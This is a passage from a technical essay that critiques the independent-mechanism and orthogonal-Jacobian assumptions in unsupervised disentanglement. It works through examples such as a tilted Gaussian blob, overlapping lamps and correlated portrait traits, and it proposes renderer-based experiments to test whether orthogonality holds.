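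This evidence is more favourable to specialisation than the results of Mittal and colleagues, but it doesn't show whether an expert with a clear role corresponds to a mechanism. Mittal and colleagues could check whether each module had learned one of the rules behind their data because they knew those rules. Nobody has a list of the mechanisms behind human language to check the experts against.

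## Is the assumption justified outside causal inference?

Gresele and colleagues apply the ICM principle to hidden factors by treating each factor's influence on the observations as a causal mechanism. These influences might not behave like mechanisms, which would weaken the case for applying the principle to them. Simon and colleagues drop the causal interpretation and make orthogonal influence part of the definition of a factor, but the factors people care about might not fit that definition.

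### Is a partial derivative a mechanism?

Gresele and colleagues support their broader use of the word "mechanism" with two quotations. The philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote that causal processes, interactions and laws "provide the mechanisms by which the world works", and the sociologist Charles Tilly defined mechanisms as "events that alter relations among some specified set of elements". In this sense, a partial derivative reflects a mechanism because it describes how the observations change when one source changes slightly.

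The assumption works well for a cocktail party, where sound travels separately from each speaker to the microphones. It works less well for a picture, because an object's horizontal and vertical positions describe the same object, and the same light carries both to the camera.

The original principle relates the voices at the party to the room and places no condition on the parts of the mixing function. Gresele and colleagues accept that IMA addresses "a different question". They also note that their condition always holds when there is only one source, although the standard case in causal inference has one cause and one effect.

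The original principle gives a reason to expect the Jacobian's columns to share information. Both speakers' columns depend on the same microphones and walls. If someone unplugs three of ten microphones, both columns have zeros in the same three places, so one column helps to describe the other. The algorithmic Markov condition implies that objects with a common cause should be independent only given that cause. If the speakers' positions are chosen independently, the columns are therefore independent given the microphones and walls, a weaker claim than IMA's.

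In nonlinear mixing, the columns also constrain each other mathematically, because they are derivatives of one function. Take polar coordinates, and suppose someone knows only how distance affects the position: the column is (cos θ, sin θ) everywhere. Integrating over r gives

$$\mathbf{f}(r,\theta) = r\,(\cos\theta, \sin\theta) + \mathbf{g}(\theta),$$

where **g** is unknown. The angle's column must then be r(−sin θ, cos θ) plus a term that depends on the angle alone. One column has determined most of the other.

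Separate change is also a problem. To alter the effect of distance and leave the angle's column as it is, one can only add a displacement that depends on r and not on θ. Any such addition that changes the distance column breaks the orthogonality at some angles. With linear mixing, a speaker can cross the room without changing anyone else's column, but the angle between the columns generally changes on the way. Exact orthogonality would have to be restored by a matching move from another speaker, which is the kind of coordination that the ICM principle excludes. (These arguments are new, and they count against exact orthogonality more than against the approximate kind.)

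### Orthogonality as a definition

Simon and colleagues avoid these difficulties by not claiming that the factors are causes. They define a concept as something that controls its own aspect of the observation. They call orthogonality a "definitional criterion" rather than a property to verify in a given data set.

Defining a criterion doesn't establish that position, colour or hair length meets it, but Simon and colleagues also make factual claims that could be false. They argue that their criterion matches how people intuitively distinguish concepts, and they cite successful experiments on images as support. Matthes and colleagues, who also define factors by their effects, are more explicit about this possibility and describe the kinds of scene in which each of their criteria fails.

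The definition can also make concepts depend on the data set. Simon and colleagues discuss a ball on a field, whose position can be described in Cartesian or polar coordinates. Both coordinate systems give orthogonal columns if the observation is the position itself. Simon and colleagues prefer Cartesian coordinates because all combinations of x and y can occur on a rectangular field. On a curved section of running track, all combinations of radius and angle can occur instead, so the same ball would have different concepts there.

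The definition can exclude a factor as familiar as hue. The regularity condition in Simon and colleagues' theorem requires the two ends of a factor's range to give different observations. But hues form a circle, and cutting it anywhere produces two ends with the same colour. Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, found a practical version of this problem when they trained a β-VAE on objects that varied in hue and size. The latent variable most associated with hue covered only part of the colour circle, and which part depended on the starting image.

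The closest published objection is about causal models in general. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, ask what makes a real action count as an intervention in a model. (Gresele is also the first author of the original IMA paper.) In their opening dialogue, Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave the distribution of A unchanged. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A now always equals 1. Sofia replies that Omar must have intervened on A too, and she accepts only a later attempt whose result matches her prediction.

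If Sofia judges actions this way, no result can count against her. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this circular interpretation, every causal model that fits data collected without interventions is also valid for interventions, so no experiment can falsify it. They also analyse five non-circular interpretations and conclude that testing a causal model always relies on assumptions about which actions implement which interventions.

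They do not discuss orthogonality, but if a supposed factor turns out not to be orthogonal to another, a defender of the definition could make Sofia's move and reply that the experimenter changed two concepts at once. To prevent this, the experimenter has to decide, before measuring a factor's effect, what counts as changing that factor alone. This is easy with a renderer, a program that draws images from chosen factor values, because its programmer has already given each factor its own setting.

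### The position of a tilted blob

Suppose a renderer draws one bright blob on a black background. Its brightness at the point **u** is

$$I(\mathbf{u}) = \exp\left(-\tfrac12(\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{c})^\top \mathbf{C}^{-1}(\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{c})\right),$$

where $\mathbf{c} = (c_1, c_2)$ contains the horizontal and vertical position of the centre. The matrix **C** describes the shape. For a blob with standard deviations 2 and 1, tilted by 45 degrees,

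$$\mathbf{C} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf{C}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.625 & -0.375 \\ -0.375 & 0.625 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The horizontal and vertical positions are textbook independent factors. The renderer can draw them independently, and a user can change either one alone. A small change in $c_i$ changes the brightness at each point by

$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial c_i} = I(\mathbf{u})\,\bigl[\mathbf{C}^{-1}(\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{c})\bigr]_i.$$

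The inner product of the two columns multiplies these changes pixel by pixel and adds up the results. If the pixels are small and the blob lies well inside the image, the sum is close to an integral over the plane. The integrand contains I², which is again a Gaussian shape, with covariance matrix **C**/2. The inner products are therefore proportional to the entries of

$$\mathbf{C}^{-1}\,\frac{\mathbf{C}}{2}\,\mathbf{C}^{-1} = \tfrac12\,\mathbf{C}^{-1}.$$

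The cosine of the angle between the columns is −0.375/0.625 = −0.6, so the lines along them meet at 53 degrees instead of 90. The IMA contrast is 0.223.

The sign is negative because moving the blob up partly undoes the change from moving it right. The blob stretches from the lower left to the upper right, so moving it right brightens its lower-right side and darkens its upper-left side, while moving it up does the reverse. If the blob were a very long streak, moving it right and up by the same amount would slide it along itself and change almost nothing in the picture.

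Adding more pixels does not make the columns nearly orthogonal, because it only brings the sum closer to the integral, which still gives −0.6. Ghosh and colleagues prove that many observations make the columns nearly orthogonal if the columns point in random directions. Here the columns come from the shape of one object, so that assumption does not hold.

If the blob is round, or if its long axis is horizontal or vertical, the cosine is 0. The causal relation between position and image is the same in those cases, so orthogonality here depends on the symmetry of the shape, not on whether the two positions are independent mechanisms. Orthogonality can also come from convention. Gresele and colleagues suggest that IMA may suit robot dynamics and physics, where orthogonal reference frames are common, but people often choose such frames because they simplify the equations.

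The blob's positions along its own long and short axes do have orthogonal effects, but they can't vary freely if the centre can be anywhere in an upright square. The axes lie along the square's diagonals, and a point far along one diagonal leaves little room to move along the other. The images form a surface that can be flattened, without stretching, into a diamond with corners of 53 and 127 degrees. A model that satisfies Simon and colleagues' conditions would have to map a square onto this surface and keep its corners at 90 degrees, which is impossible, so by their definition no pair of concepts describes where this blob is.

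Lamps are a simpler example. Light adds, so if pixel values are proportional to the light received, the column for a lamp's brightness is the image the lamp would produce alone at unit brightness. No entry is negative, so the inner product of two lamps' columns is zero only if they light no pixel in common. If each lamp lights 100 pixels equally and they share 50, the cosine is 0.5, even if the lamps have separate switches and power supplies.

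### Concert halls and correlated traits

A concert hall's architect tunes the acoustics to the stage, which makes the singers' columns nearly parallel. Suppose there are many seats, and each singer's level varies from seat to seat with a standard deviation of 10% of its average, independently of the other singer's. The cosine between two singers' columns is then about 1/1.01 = 0.99. The columns are only 8 degrees apart, and the contrast is 1.96. (The numbers are illustrative.)

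The example shows that tuning can destroy orthogonality, but columns can also be far from orthogonal without it. Two guests who happen to stand side by side at a party have nearly parallel columns although nobody has tuned anything, so a large contrast is not good evidence of coordination. A small contrast doesn't rule coordination out either, because a sound engineer who tunes the microphones to the speakers, aiming each directional microphone at one of them, produces nearly perpendicular columns.

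The singers also remain separate causes. Either can stop while the other continues, and a listener would not doubt that there are two. If the purpose is to recover the factors people regard as separate, the orthogonality condition would be misleading for a concert recording.

Hair length and gender pose a different problem, because the dependence is between the factors and not between their effects on the image. To take derivatives at all, one has to treat gender as a continuous score for appearance. Suppose the score's direct effect on a portrait, **g**, is perpendicular to the effect of hair length, **h**, and equally strong. If people with a score one unit higher also have hair half a unit longer on average, then letting the hair follow the score changes the portrait by **g** + 0.5**h**. The cosine between this combined effect and **h** is

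$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{1+0.5^2}} \approx 0.45.$$

The correlation makes two models possible. The first has the factors "gender score" and "hair length", and the second has "gender score with the usual hair" and "hair length compared with the usual". Orthogonality favours the first, whose columns are **g** and **h**. This supports Simon and colleagues, since a method that required statistical independence would favour the second if deviations from the usual length were independent of the score. But the result assumes that **g** and **h** are perpendicular. Long hair covers the jaw and ears, so the two traits affect some of the same pixels, and the angle between **g** and **h** would have to be measured.

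### Is approximate orthogonality enough?

Defenders can answer most of these examples by pointing out that real influences need only be roughly orthogonal. Gresele and colleagues postulate in their conclusion that influences are "approximately independent". Training depends on whether the true factors have a lower contrast than the spurious solutions that fit the same data.

For the blob, one can calculate this for a particular rival. Let both positions be uniform and independent, and apply the rotated-Gaussian map with an angle of 45 degrees, which gives two other independent factors that fit the images equally well. The table compares the average contrasts for a blob tilted by 45 degrees. (The calculation is new.)

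| Length of the blob relative to its width | Cosine between position effects | Contrast of the true positions | Contrast of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.60 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 3 | −0.80 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 5 | −0.92 | 0.96 | 0.68 |

At 2 to 1, the true positions still have a lower penalty than this rival, although some other rival might do better. From just under 3 to 1 upwards, the rival has the lower penalty. Approximate orthogonality is therefore a reasonable defence for mildly elongated shapes, but not for long, thin ones such as a pencil or a person's arm.

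The same comparison is possible for any renderer with known, continuous factors. One draws an image, changes one factor slightly, draws it again and divides the difference between the two images by the size of the change, which gives a column of the Jacobian. Repeating this for every factor at many settings gives the average contrast. Since the distribution of the factors is known, one can also build rivals and compute their contrasts.

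Gupta and colleagues used such finite differences to measure the lengths of the columns for hue and size. Changing the hue affects every pixel of an object, while changing the size affects only a thin band at its edge. They predicted that the length of the hue column would grow in proportion to the size s, and that of the size column in proportion to √s. Their measurements on rendered images came close to this. The result rules out a local isometry, in which both lengths would be constant. It doesn't rule out orthogonality, which allows columns of any length, or even a conformal map, because measuring size by its square root makes both lengths proportional to s. Testing orthogonality would require measuring the angle between the columns on the same images.

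Such a test should not average signed cosines, because positive and negative values can cancel. If a renderer draws the 2-to-1 blob at every tilt equally often, the cosines average 0, but the average contrast is still 0.12. The test also needs a renderer that can change the factors by small amounts. The factors in dSprites and 3DShapes come in discrete steps, so Gupta and colleagues built FactoShapes, a data set with continuous factors.

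### Choosing another observation space

A defender can also argue that pixels are the wrong observations. Orthogonality already depends on the sensors' units, so we have to choose how to describe the image, and another description might be better. For example, a program could replace the image of the blob with the coordinates of its brightest point. The horizontal and vertical positions would then have perpendicular effects, whatever the blob's shape.

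This reply proves too much, because it works for any invertible mixing function, even one whose factors are spurious. Applying the function's inverse to the data gives a new description in which the columns are perpendicular. Finding the description that makes the true factors orthogonal can therefore be as hard as finding the factors themselves.

The reply is informative only if the observation space is chosen without using the factors. With a renderer, one could compute the contrast in the internal features of an existing vision network, using factors and shapes that played no part in choosing those features, and compare it with the contrast in pixels. One would also need to do this for the rival models, because a space that lowers every model's contrast equally would not help identify the right one.

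### Useful without being true

The most modest defence of the assumption is that it can lead to better representations even if it is false. Some assumption is needed anyway, since *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* proves that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without one.

There is some evidence that the assumption is useful for images. Simon and colleagues cite Wei, Shi and colleagues (2021), *Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation*, as a success on realistic data, and Allen cites Kumar and Poole, who improved the separation of factors by making the decoder's columns more orthogonal. Allen also trained VAEs on dSprites with either diagonal or full Gaussian posteriors, averaging over five runs. With diagonal posteriors, which favour orthogonal columns, separation improved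 as β increased, and individual latent variables matched different factors. This trend did not appear with full posteriors. Allen's experiment is a closer comparison than Simon and colleagues' experiment with a normalising flow.

These results show that orthogonality is often a helpful bias, but they don't explain why. The true factors may be roughly orthogonal in these data, or the penalty may help through a side effect, such as smoother decoders. The benefit may also vary with the training task, as Li and colleagues found for causal constraints.

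One could separate these explanations by rendering blobs of increasing length, training the same model on them with and without the penalty, and measuring how well it recovers the two positions. Once the blobs are about three times as long as they are wide, the penalty favours at least one wrong solution over the true positions. If the penalty stopped helping at that point, its benefit would seem to depend on the assumption being roughly true. If it still improved recovery for blobs five times as long as they are wide, the orthogonality of the true factors could not explain the benefit.
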